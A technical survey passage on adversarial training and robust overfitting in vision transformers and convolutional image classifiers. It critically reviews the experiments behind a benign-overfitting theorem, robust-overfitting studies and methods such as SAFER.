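The theorem for the simplified vision transformer can require patches of $10^{16}$ numbers for 100 images, so experiments can only test whether its predictions also hold at ordinary sizes. Zhang and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in artificial images, in noisy versions of three image datasets, and in a pretrained transformer with one trainable layer.

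### Artificial images

Each artificial image had 16 patches of 1,024 numbers. One patch contained the class signal, and the other 15 contained Gaussian noise with variance 0.4 per coordinate. Zhang and colleagues trained the network from the theorem, with $d_h=128$, on $n=2$ to 22 correctly labelled images with an SNR between 0.16 and 16. They stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01 and tested the network on 100 new images. The attack was 20-step PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\tau=0.05\|\mu\|$.

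Clean and robust accuracy were both high when $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ was large and low when it was small, with a clear boundary along a curve of constant $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$. With 22 images, the network overfitted the training data, but its robust test accuracy kept improving only if the SNR was large.

This goes beyond the theorem, which proves only that a large enough $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is sufficient for benign overfitting under attack, not that it is necessary. The results are for accuracy, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured test loss in a similar simulation without an attacker.

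All these runs fall outside the theorem's conditions. For 22 images and $d_h=128$, the patch dimension should exceed $22^2\times128\approx62{,}000$, or about 620 million once the target loss of 0.01 is included. The learning rate of 0.1 is far above the theorem's limit, which is about 0.0002 at an SNR of 1. The proof also requires $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ above 15,360 for 16 patches, but the largest value tested was $22\times16^2=5{,}632$. The pattern therefore extends beyond the cases the proof covers, and the proof does not explain why it appears in these runs.

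The exact shape of the boundary is hard to establish from so few images. If $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ determines the boundary, the SNR there should fall by a factor of 3.3 between 2 and 22 images. If $n\cdot\text{SNR}^4$ does, as in the clean error bound for ReLU convolutional networks at a fixed dimension, it should fall by a factor of 1.8. This difference is small on a plot that covers a hundredfold range of SNR, and an accuracy of 90% measured on 100 images has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

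Memorised noise may not be the only cause of the failures. In another set of runs, the SNR was 12, so even two training images gave $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2=288$, yet robustness improved only when there were many images. If labels are drawn at random, half of all two-image training sets contain only one class, and the network then cannot learn the other.

If each patch has its own budget, as in the theorem, attention must have favoured the signal patch wherever robust accuracy was high. A network with uniform attention over 16 patches cannot withstand perturbations larger than $0.044\|\mu\|$, which is slightly less than the budget used here. Such a network is linear, so PGD would easily find the attacks that break it.

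The same estimate offers another explanation for the boundary. When $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is below about 110, a network with uniform attention can fit the attacked training images by memorising their noise, but above that its attention has to change for it to fit them.

### Attention under three attack budgets

Zhang and colleagues then tracked attention during training in a smaller problem with two patches, 25 training images, an SNR of 16 and $d_h=512$. They measured the *entropy* of the attention weights, $-\sum_m a_m\log a_m$, which is zero when one patch has all the weight and $\log2\approx0.69$ when the two patches share it equally.

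With a budget of $0.02\|\mu\|$, the robust training loss went to zero and the entropy went nearly to zero. With $0.1\|\mu\|$, the loss also went to zero, but more slowly. The entropy stayed high, and the value matrix $W_V$ grew more than with either of the other budgets. With $0.5\|\mu\|$, the loss did not fall and $W_V$ made no progress.

The first two results match the theorem's prediction that attention learns to select the signal patch under small attacks and stays uniform under larger ones. This is useful evidence because the proof that attention stays uniform has a gap. Low entropy alone does not show which patch attention has selected, although the signal patch is much more likely at this SNR.

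The budgets fit the theorem less well. The threshold between small and large budgets is of order $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$, which is $0.16\|\mu\|$ here if the unstated constant is 1. A budget of $0.1\|\mu\|$ would then be small, and attention should have learned, but it did not. The result is consistent with the theorem only if the constant is below about 0.62.

Attention may also have stayed uniform because the network could fit the training images without changing it. With two patches, uniform attention can withstand attacks of up to about $0.35\|\mu\|$, so training the value matrix alone is enough. Once the value matrix fits the images, the loss is close to zero and hardly any gradient remains to change the attention weights. A better test would use an attack budget at which uniform attention cannot fit the data, such as $0.06\|\mu\|$ with 16 patches.

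Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at $0.5\|\mu\|$ to their theorem that no classifier is robust when $\tau\ge\|\mu\|$, but that theorem does not apply to a budget half as large. The failure may instead be due to attention staying uniform, since $0.5\|\mu\|$ is above the limit of $0.35\|\mu\|$.

Another possible explanation is that the network ignores the order of the patches. Take one image with patches $\mu_+$ and $\xi$, and another with patches $\mu_-$ and $\xi'$. An attacker can move $\mu_+$ and $\xi'$ to their midpoint, and $\mu_-$ and $\xi$ to theirs. The two images then contain the same two patches, so the network must give them the same label. At an SNR of 16, each patch moves about $0.501\|\mu\|$, so a budget of $0.5\|\mu\|$ almost merges the classes for any network that ignores patch order. A run at $0.4\|\mu\|$ would help separate the two explanations, because uniform attention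 would still fail at that budget but the classes would not merge in this way.

### Photographs and digits with added noise

In the experiments on real images, Zhang and colleagues scaled each image to length 5 and added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. The length corresponds to $\|\mu\|$, and the noise level sets the SNR. The network had two attention layers with four heads each, followed by a fully connected stage. On MNIST they first used PGD and then APGD, the version with automatic step sizes that is part of AutoAttack. They also used APGD on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

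| Dataset | Training images | SNR | Budget $\tau/\|\mu\|$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 to 6,000 | 0.4 to 2 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.4 to 10 | 0.01 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100 to 1,000 | 0.4 to 10 | 0.10 |

The paper calls the Tiny-ImageNet budget of 0.10 weaker than the MNIST budget, although it is twice as large, so 0.10 may be a misprint for 0.01.

On all three datasets, clean and robust accuracy rose with the number of images and with the SNR. The same happened on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacker could use $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, although robust accuracy was lower.

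These results agree with the theorem but hardly test it, since almost any classifier improves with more images and less noise. The theorem predicts more specifically that accuracy should depend on $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$. On MNIST, 1,500 images at an SNR of 2 should then give about the same accuracy as 6,000 images at an SNR of 1. Zhang and colleagues instead marked where accuracy crossed a chosen level, 93% for MNIST, 65% for CIFAR-10 and 70% for Tiny-ImageNet. Reaching 70% on Tiny-ImageNet with at most 1,000 training images suggests that the task used only a few of the 200 classes.

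The noise in the experiments also differs from the noise in the theorem. It covers the whole image instead of filling separate patches, so attention cannot help by ignoring the noisy patches, as it does in the theorem. The "signal" is the entire original image, including any background unrelated to the label.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmenting data with noisy copies of images increases $n$ but lowers the SNR, so one needs enough images to compensate. None of the experiments tests this. The theorem assumes independent images, but noisy copies of one photograph share its original background.

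### How strong were the attacks?

We can compare these attacks with standard ones by converting them to the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, where a typical MNIST image has length about 9.2 and a CIFAR-10 image about 29. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was one-thirtieth of the $\ell_2$ budget in the experiments with several norms. Mądry and colleagues trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses $8/255\approx0.031$ on CIFAR-10. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) provides another comparison by measuring the average smallest change that fools an ordinarily trained network.

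| Dataset and norm | Budget after rescaling | Common budget | Average change that fools an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.015 | 0.3 | 0.066 |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | 0.46 | – | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

The $\ell_\infty$ budgets are smaller than the common one on each dataset, at a twentieth of its size for MNIST and about a third for CIFAR-10. An ordinary network would probably withstand most $\ell_\infty$ attacks of this size on MNIST, so we can learn little about adversarial training from robustness to them. The $\ell_1$ budgets, which limit the total change over all pixels, were more demanding. They are about 9 on MNIST and 6 on CIFAR-10, while the smallest changes that fooled an ordinary network averaged 6.04 and 2.87.

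The $\ell_2$ figures assume one budget for the whole image. If each patch had its own budget, as in the theorem, an image with 16 patches could change by four times as much in $\ell_2$ norm, and the CIFAR-10 attack would be stronger than the usual one.

The added noise may also have contributed to robustness. On MNIST, even at the highest SNR, the noise had an $\ell_2$ norm half that of the image and ten times the whole-image $\ell_2$ budget. A network that learns to classify such noisy images may become less sensitive to small attacks without any adversarial training. Only a comparison with ordinary training on the same images could separate the effect of the noise from that of adversarial training.

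Zhang and colleagues would also need that comparison to support a claim in their lay summary for the ICML 2026 conference. They say that adversarial training usually makes models less accurate on normal photos, and that their research proves this need not happen. Their theorem shows that clean error can be low after adversarial training on the artificial data it covers. But the experiments with photographs added noise to the images, and they do not measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on normal photos.

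### A pretrained transformer with one trainable layer

The largest network in the experiments was ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer with about 86 million parameters that Google had pretrained on roughly 21,000 image classes. Zhang and colleagues froze everything except the query, key and value matrices of the last attention layer, which contain about 1.8 million parameters. They trained these matrices adversarially on the same three datasets, using five steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of $\|\mu\|/20$. Accuracy again rose with the number of images and the SNR.

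Freezing the earlier layers makes the network resemble the one in the theorem, with a single trainable attention layer that receives fixed inputs. But the frozen layers had already been trained to recognise objects in a much larger dataset, so the last layer only has to combine useful features. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a transformer would memorise its training images if all its weights could change. Five PGD steps are also a weak test of robustness.

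There is reason to expect a full-size transformer to behave differently. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (*SAFER*, 2025) describe vision transformers as "particularly prone to adversarial overfitting" because of their many parameters and complex architecture, and say that such overfitting often harms both clean and robust accuracy.

### What a direct test would look like

No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments as of early December 2026. The closest related work, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), is about transformers that learn a task from examples in their input, not image classifiers that memorise a training set.

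None of the experiments included wrong labels, so a direct test should add them. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting point with a theory of a similar transformer trained on flipped labels without an attacker. In this theory, overfitting is again benign when $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is large enough and harmful when it is too small. As written, the paper's data model chooses the signal patch to match the observed label, so a flipped label would still agree with its image. This is probably a slip, because the paper's error bounds treat flipped labels as errors.

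An experiment with artificial images could flip 10% of the training labels and use an SNR near 1, because at an SNR of 16 no classifier could fit the wrong labels under the $0.05\|\mu\|$ attack. Three networks should be trained on the same data: one with trainable attention, one with attention fixed at $1/M$, and one trained without attacks. Repeating the runs with $d$ between 1,000 and 30,000 would show whether the boundary depends on $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ alone. The experiment should also record the attention weight on the signal patch in new images, where, according to the theory, attention should be less focused than in training.

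In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a full transformer, ViT-Base, on 10,000 blurred or noisy photographs and calculated the attention entropy in every layer. Fine-tuning on blur changed the difference in entropy between clean and blurred images, while fine-tuning on noise had little effect in the later layers. They interpret the sign of this difference inconsistently, so it is unclear whether blur training made attention more focused. Their corruptions were random or fixed rather than chosen by an attacker, but the same measurement would work under adversarial training.

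The main test would be to adversarially train every layer of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation radius of $8/255$ and 10% of the training labels flipped, until it fits the attacked images and their wrong labels. A second network would be trained the same way on the correct labels, and AutoAttack would be used to measure both networks' robust error on correctly labelled test images. If the first network's error were only slightly higher than the second's, fitting the wrong labels would have done little harm. Calling the overfitting benign would also require showing that neither network had been substantially more robust earlier in training.

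## Robust overfitting in image classifiers trained in practice

Long adversarial training on photographs usually makes a network less robust on new images, even when almost all the training labels are correct. Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks.

### From a large gap to a rising error

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network, a large CNN, on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The network fitted the whole training set under attack and classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, but only 47% of attacked ones. On MNIST, a similar procedure gave around 90% accuracy on attacked test images, close to the training accuracy.

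Two years later, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that such networks are more robust partway through training than at the end. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the robust test error reached a low of 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4%, while the robust training loss kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets:

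| Dataset | Attack budget | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
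| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

For ImageNet, they continued training robust models that other researchers had released, and the final $\ell_\infty$ error fluctuated widely between epochs.

This overfitting is not benign. On CIFAR-10, the network's robust error was 8 points lower before it overfitted, so its final error is well above the best achievable.

Stopping training early worked as well as newer training methods. The best known of these was TRADES, which trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the network's predictions for an image before and after an attack. Its published robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%. Rice and colleagues got 42.3% from ordinary PGD training stopped at its best epoch, with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack. When they let TRADES run to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They chose the best epoch using the test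 set, but this made little difference. With a smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet, choosing the epoch using 1,000 held-out training images gave an error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% using the test set.

The sudden cut in the learning rate does not cause robust overfitting. With smoother schedules, robust test error still rose, though more gradually, and its lowest value was higher. Sufficiently wide networks had lower best and final robust test errors, but a large gap between the two remained.

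### Are the labels wrong for attacked images?

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) attributed robust overfitting to training with *one-hot* labels, which set the target probability to 1 for the assigned class and 0 for every other class. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and even a good classifier should be unsure about them after an attack. Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that networks memorise full confidence on these images late in training and become less robust as a result.

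They first tested whether a network can memorise attacked images. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained a wide ResNet with an attack budget of 8/255. With TRADES, the network reached nearly 100% training accuracy even under attack. Ordinary PGD training failed to converge with any architecture, optimiser or budget they tried, because its gradients changed too abruptly between steps. It converged when they started with the loss on clean images and gradually shifted to attacked ones. Li and Li's memorisation theorem also requires some weight on clean images.

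When only some labels were random, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the noise rate until training failed. This suggests that fitting wrong labels harms generalization on CIFAR-10, unlike in the theorems for linear models and two-layer networks.

To support their explanation of robust overfitting, Dong, Xu and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting weights and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, so they matched on which of two images was harder about 92% of the time. Difficulty therefore depends largely on the image. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that memorising the hard images causes the loss of robustness.

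*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) makes the related argument that an attack makes an image look more like another class, yet training keeps the original label. If attacked cat images have, say, a 90% chance of being cats, labelling all of them "cat" acts like a noise rate of 10%. This differs from the rate $\beta$ in the theorems, which is the fraction of labels that are wrong before any attack.

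They derived a lower bound on this implicit noise. Its main term is proportional to $\tau(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average probability that a clean image belongs to its assigned class. Larger budgets and more ambiguous images should therefore cause more noise. The proof assumes that the probability of the assigned class curves upwards in every direction around an image, which is impossible where that probability peaks, so the experiments are better evidence than the bound.

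Dong, Liu and Shang used a robust network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images adversarially, once, and then trained a new network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. The new network clearly overfitted when the perturbation budget was 16/255, but not when it was trained on the original images or on images with random perturbations of 80/255. The direction of the perturbation therefore matters as well as its size.

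They also found less robust overfitting when they trained only on images that an ensemble of networks classified confidently. Removing ambiguous images could also explain why overfitting was milder on Chen and colleagues' filtered version of CIFAR-10.

Robust overfitting may be temporary. When Dong, Liu and Shang trained a large network at a fixed learning rate for more than 1,000 epochs, its robust test error fell, rose, and eventually fell again. The error of a medium-sized network only fell and then rose, while that of a small network fell throughout. Standard training can produce the same pattern as in the large network when many training labels are wrong.

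### Attacks that become harder to learn from

The attacks in adversarial training change as the network changes. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, tested whether this makes the training data harder to learn from. They saved a network at many points during adversarial training and used each saved version to attack the training and test images. They then trained a new network from scratch on each set of attacked training images, without further attacks, and tested it on the test images attacked using the same saved version.

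On CIFAR-10, the new networks' test error rose from 3.6% to 23.89% between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, just as robust overfitting began in the original network. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. On MNIST, the error stayed low and robust overfitting did not occur. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced both the new networks' errors and the original network's robust generalisation gap.

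The new networks inherited no weights from the original one, so the attacked images themselves must have become harder to learn from. Tian and Mao found that the perturbations became smaller over time but pointed in more varied directions. This could matter because the attack uses the correct label, so a consistent perturbation may reveal the class, and more varied perturbations would remove this clue. The early error of 3.6% is surprisingly low for attacked images, slightly below the 4% that they give for ordinary training on clean ones.

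The experiment does not show which change comes first. Harder training data could cause overfitting, but a network that memorises individual images might also produce more varied attacks.

### Sharp minima and forgotten features

Another explanation concerns the *sharpness* of the solution, or how much a small change $v$ to the weights $w$ can raise the training loss:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le r} L(w+v)-L(w).$$

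If the loss is sharp, the slight difference between training and test data may raise it substantially. Dong, Xu and colleagues compared four measures of complexity on a set of networks, including some trained on random labels. Three did not reliably predict the gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data. The fourth, the flatness of the loss as the weights change, was more reliable, but a correlation across networks does not show that sharpness causes the gap.

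*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines which features a network stops using. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, so detecting a wheel helps to rule out animals, but it also raises the "truck" score for a picture of a car, which helps an attacker. Once the robust training loss is fairly low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only one class has.

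To measure this, they calculated how much each internal feature contributed to the correct class's score on attacked test images, then added up the similarities between classes. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, this total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the most robust epoch, then fell to 9.0 by the end. Robust accuracy rose from 36.9% to 47.8%, then fell to 42.5%. In ordinary training, the total changed little in the later epochs.

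Wei and colleagues also proved, for a simplified three-class problem, that minimising the robust loss removes shared features above a certain budget, even though keeping them would improve robust accuracy. But the theorem uses the average loss over the whole data distribution, so there is no finite training set to memorise. The result therefore points to a fault in the loss rather than overfitting in the usual sense.

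*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also examines the training objective as a possible cause of robust overfitting. In its proposed alternative, the attacker searches directly for a class that scores higher than the correct one, instead of maximising the training loss. It reports that this "eliminates robust overfitting" in its experiments, but elsewhere says only that the method mitigates it.

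These explanations may each be partly right, but some conflict. Tian and Mao point out that Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to images with high loss under attack, while another group attributes it to images with low loss.

### Too little data

Robust classification can require many more examples than ordinary classification. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for two Gaussian clouds like those in the linear theorems, with $\|\mu\|=\sqrt d$ and a noise level $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example can then be enough for a clean error below 1%. Suppose the attack has $\ell_\infty$ size $\tau$, where $\tau$ is not very small and is at most $1/4$. Multiplying each example by its label and averaging the results gives a robust error below 1% if there are at least a constant times $\tau^2\sqrt d$ examples. With fewer than a constant times $\tau^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples,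 every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of about one half.

For example, if inputs have 10,000 dimensions, $\sigma=5$ and every coordinate of $\mu$ is $+1$ or $-1$, a classifier made from one training example, $\theta=yx$, is almost always right on clean inputs. But its weights consist mostly of that example's noise, and an attacker can exploit every weight. With $\tau=0.25$, the attack succeeds on about half of new inputs. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in the weights about threefold, and the same attack then almost never succeeds.

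Lack of data can explain why robust accuracy is low on CIFAR-10, but it does not by itself explain why accuracy falls after the best epoch, because the training set stays the same. More data do seem to help with both problems. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled, the lowest robust error of their 18-layer ResNet fell from 46.7% to 40.2%. The learning curve showed no severe overfitting, but the error fluctuated so much that it averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs.

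### Do small budgets prevent it?

The theorems on benign overfitting all require the attack to be limited in strength, and Zhang and colleagues describe the range for their transformer as "a moderate perturbation budget". Experiments on CIFAR-10 likewise show less robust overfitting at smaller budgets. Dong, Xu and colleagues saw none when the budget was small. Wei and colleagues compared $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 255 and found only a slight effect at 2/255. At that budget, the network's use of shared features also hardly changed between the best and last epochs.

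Above 8/255, Wei and colleagues report that robust overfitting becomes weaker again. Their figures support this in percentage points, but the relative loss is almost constant:

| Training budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

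Whether a perturbation budget counts as small depends on the data. On MNIST, Tian and Mao found no robust overfitting with a budget of 0.3, almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so rounding each pixel to the closer extreme undoes the attack. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding such a rounding step to a network gave nearly the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1.

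On ImageNet, Rice and colleagues saw robust error rise by 31.8 points with an $\ell_2$ budget of about 0.3, even though an ImageNet input typically has around 150,000 coordinates. On CIFAR-10, it rose by only 2.7 points, despite a larger budget of 0.5 and much smaller images.

The experiments agree with the theorems only in a general way. As the budget approaches zero, adversarial training becomes ordinary training, which rarely overfits badly on these datasets, so almost any theory would predict less robust overfitting at small budgets. These runs also used the datasets' own labels, so they do not show that a network can fit many wrong labels harmlessly when the attack is weak.

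### What reduces robust overfitting

Several methods keep the network from becoming fully confident in the training labels. *Label smoothing* moves a little of the target probability to the other classes. *Distillation* trains the network partly on another network's predictions, and can be combined with averaging the weights from different points in training. *Temporal ensembling* penalises the network for moving away from a running average of its earlier predictions. Dong, Xu and colleagues, who introduced temporal ensembling into adversarial training, compared these methods using an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They also tested co-teaching, in which two networks select training examples for each other and leave out those whose labels seem wrong.

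| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy, best epoch | AutoAttack accuracy, final epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| Co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% |

The best methods almost remove the late decline in robust test accuracy, but they improve on the best epoch of ordinary adversarial training by less than 3 points. Early stopping alone therefore provides most of their gain.

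Dong, Liu and Shang got a similar result by training a network on the predictions of a previously trained robust network with the same design. They used held-out images to decide how confident those predictions should be and how much weight to give the original labels. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the drop in AutoAttack accuracy from 5.93 to 0.25 points. Without this method, clean accuracy rose from 82.67% to 84.91% while robust accuracy fell, so anyone monitoring only clean accuracy would have missed the problem.

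Standard regularisation was less effective than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tuned weight decay, *cutout* (which hides part of each training image) and *mixup* (which blends pairs of images and their labels). The final robust errors were 55.2%, 48.8% and 49.1% respectively, compared with 46.9% for early stopping.

Early stopping and softer labels both reduce the damage from overfitting by preventing the network from fitting the original labels completely, so they are not examples of benign overfitting. Extra data come closer to benign overfitting, since Rice and colleagues' network still fitted its attacked training images without a steady rise in test error. Wei and colleagues note that artificially generated images can also improve robustness, but that using them requires much more data and computation.

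Robust overfitting remained an unsolved problem in 2026. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a "central failure mode" and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly alleviate it. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes the gap between robust training and test error as a persistent challenge.

### Do vision transformers show it too?

Gopal and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs. Its clean and robust accuracy both declined late in training, whereas in the convolutional networks above, clean accuracy usually kept rising as robust accuracy fell. The transformer's curves do not include robust training loss, so they cannot show whether the network was memorising its training images or had become difficult to optimise.

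In separate work on the same architecture, Wei and colleagues compared the most robust and final versions of an adversarially trained DeiT-Ti and found the same loss of shared features as in convolutional networks.

Gopal and colleagues attribute the decline to a few sharp layers. Their method, SAFER, estimates a layer's sharpness by adding up the lengths of the robust loss gradients with respect to that layer's weights. After an initial period of adversarial training, it selects about 5% of the layers (two of 36 in DeiT-Ti) and freezes the rest. It trains the selected layers with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. SAFER ranks the layers again every ten epochs.

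The sharpest layers were almost the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but differed between architectures. They lay between layers 8 and 16 in DeiT-Ti and between layers 4 and 50 in Swin-B, a larger transformer. DeiT-Ti reached a higher AutoAttack accuracy with SAFER (50.1%) than with randomly selected layers (45.4%) or with the first selection kept throughout (47.5%). This shows that the selected layers are useful to train, but not necessarily that they cause overfitting. A large gradient means only that the loss is sensitive to a layer, and the measure does not compare training error with test error.

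The size of the improvement depends heavily on the attack. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03:

| Network | Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | SAM on all layers | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | PGD, 20 steps | 48.1% | 54.5% | 68.5% |
| DeiT-Ti | AutoAttack | 43.6% | 45.1% | 50.1% |
| ViT-S | PGD, 20 steps | 50.9% | 52.1% | 68.9% |
| ViT-S | AutoAttack | 46.4% | 48.1% | 50.1% |
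| ViT-B | PGD, 20 steps | 53.0% | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| ViT-B | AutoAttack | 49.1% | 51.8% | 53.5% |

With SAFER, PGD misses many adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds. DeiT-Ti's accuracy is 18 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, compared with 4.5 points after ordinary adversarial training. Gopal and colleagues report that 100 PGD steps reduce accuracy only to 68.0%, and conclude that the attack has converged. But extra steps do not help if the gradient misdirects the attack, so the AutoAttack figures are more reliable. Under AutoAttack, SAFER gains 4 to 7 points over ordinary adversarial training on these three networks, and 2 to 5 over SAM on all layers.

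Gopal and colleagues report typical gains of around 5% and a maximum of 20%. Some gains are also large under AutoAttack, including 19 points for ConViT-S, a transformer with a built-in tendency towards convolution-like attention. Ordinary adversarial training gave that network a clean accuracy of only 54%, which suggests that it had trained poorly. Another method designed for transformers reached 48.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.0% for SAFER.

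Methods developed for convolutional networks may not transfer to transformers. CLAT, from *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* (2025), also trains only selected layers and has reported gains of over 2%. In Gopal and colleagues' comparison, it raised the PGD accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet from 53.6% to 55.4% but lowered that of the vision transformer DeiT-Ti from 48.1% to 46.3%. They think this is because transformers contain several types of layer whose outputs are hard to compare. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2023) takes a simpler approach for vision transformers, penalising the curvature of the robust loss in the top layer alone.

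The evidence does not establish Gopal and colleagues' suggestion that transformers overfit more than convolutional networks. The transformers' parameter counts are not a sufficient reason to think so, since Rice and colleagues found that wider convolutional networks were more robust even after overfitting. A fair comparison would train both kinds of network on the same images with equally careful tuning, and record the robust training loss and AutoAttack error throughout training. Repeating it at several attack budgets would also test whether transformers stop overfitting when the attack is small, as we would expect from the theorem for the simplified network.

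## Are vision transformers easier to attack than convolutional networks?

After ordinary training, attacks of the usual size defeat almost every image classifier, whether it is a vision transformer or a convolutional network. After adversarial training, the best designs of both kinds are about equally robust when trained the same way. Larger gaps between published models come mostly from differences in training, data and model size, so they are weak evidence about whether attention helps.

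### Transformers after ordinary training

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) argued early on, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, that transformers are harder to attack. They ran AutoAttack on publicly released ImageNet classifiers trained without attacked images. The table gives robust accuracy for three $\ell_\infty$ budgets, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Network | Type | $\tau=0.001$ | $\tau=0.003$ | $\tau=0.01$ |
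|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | transformer | 59.8% | 26.0% | 0.1% |
| Swin-S | transformer with local attention | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | patches without attention | 34.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

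The plain transformers are clearly ahead at the smallest budget, 0.001, but that is only about a quarter of one brightness level on the usual 0–255 scale. A change that small would disappear if the attacker saved the image in an ordinary 8-bit file. The common ImageNet budget of $4/255$ is about 16 times as large, and every network in the table has already failed at 0.01.

Attention does not obviously explain the lead. MLP-Mixer, which mixes image patches using fixed weights instead of attention, did better than every CNN tested, while Swin-S, which uses attention within small windows, did worse than most of them. Training also matters a great deal. The ViT-B/16 trained with SAM, the sharpness-aware method that SAFER also uses, scored 20 points higher than the standard version, although the two also differed in pre-training. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) attributes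 the 59.8% figure to adversarial training, but that network was trained only on clean images.

The transformers' size and extensive pre-training, which critics of such comparisons often cite, cannot explain the whole gap. DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters and no extra training data, kept 48.9% accuracy under PGD at the smallest budget, compared with 28.2% for a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters. Two CNNs pre-trained on 100 million and 940 million images were no more robust than CNNs trained on ImageNet alone. Differences in training recipe are a more serious concern, because each network's designers had tuned its recipe separately. Shao and colleagues kept the separate recipes deliberately, arguing that a shared recipe could favour one design.

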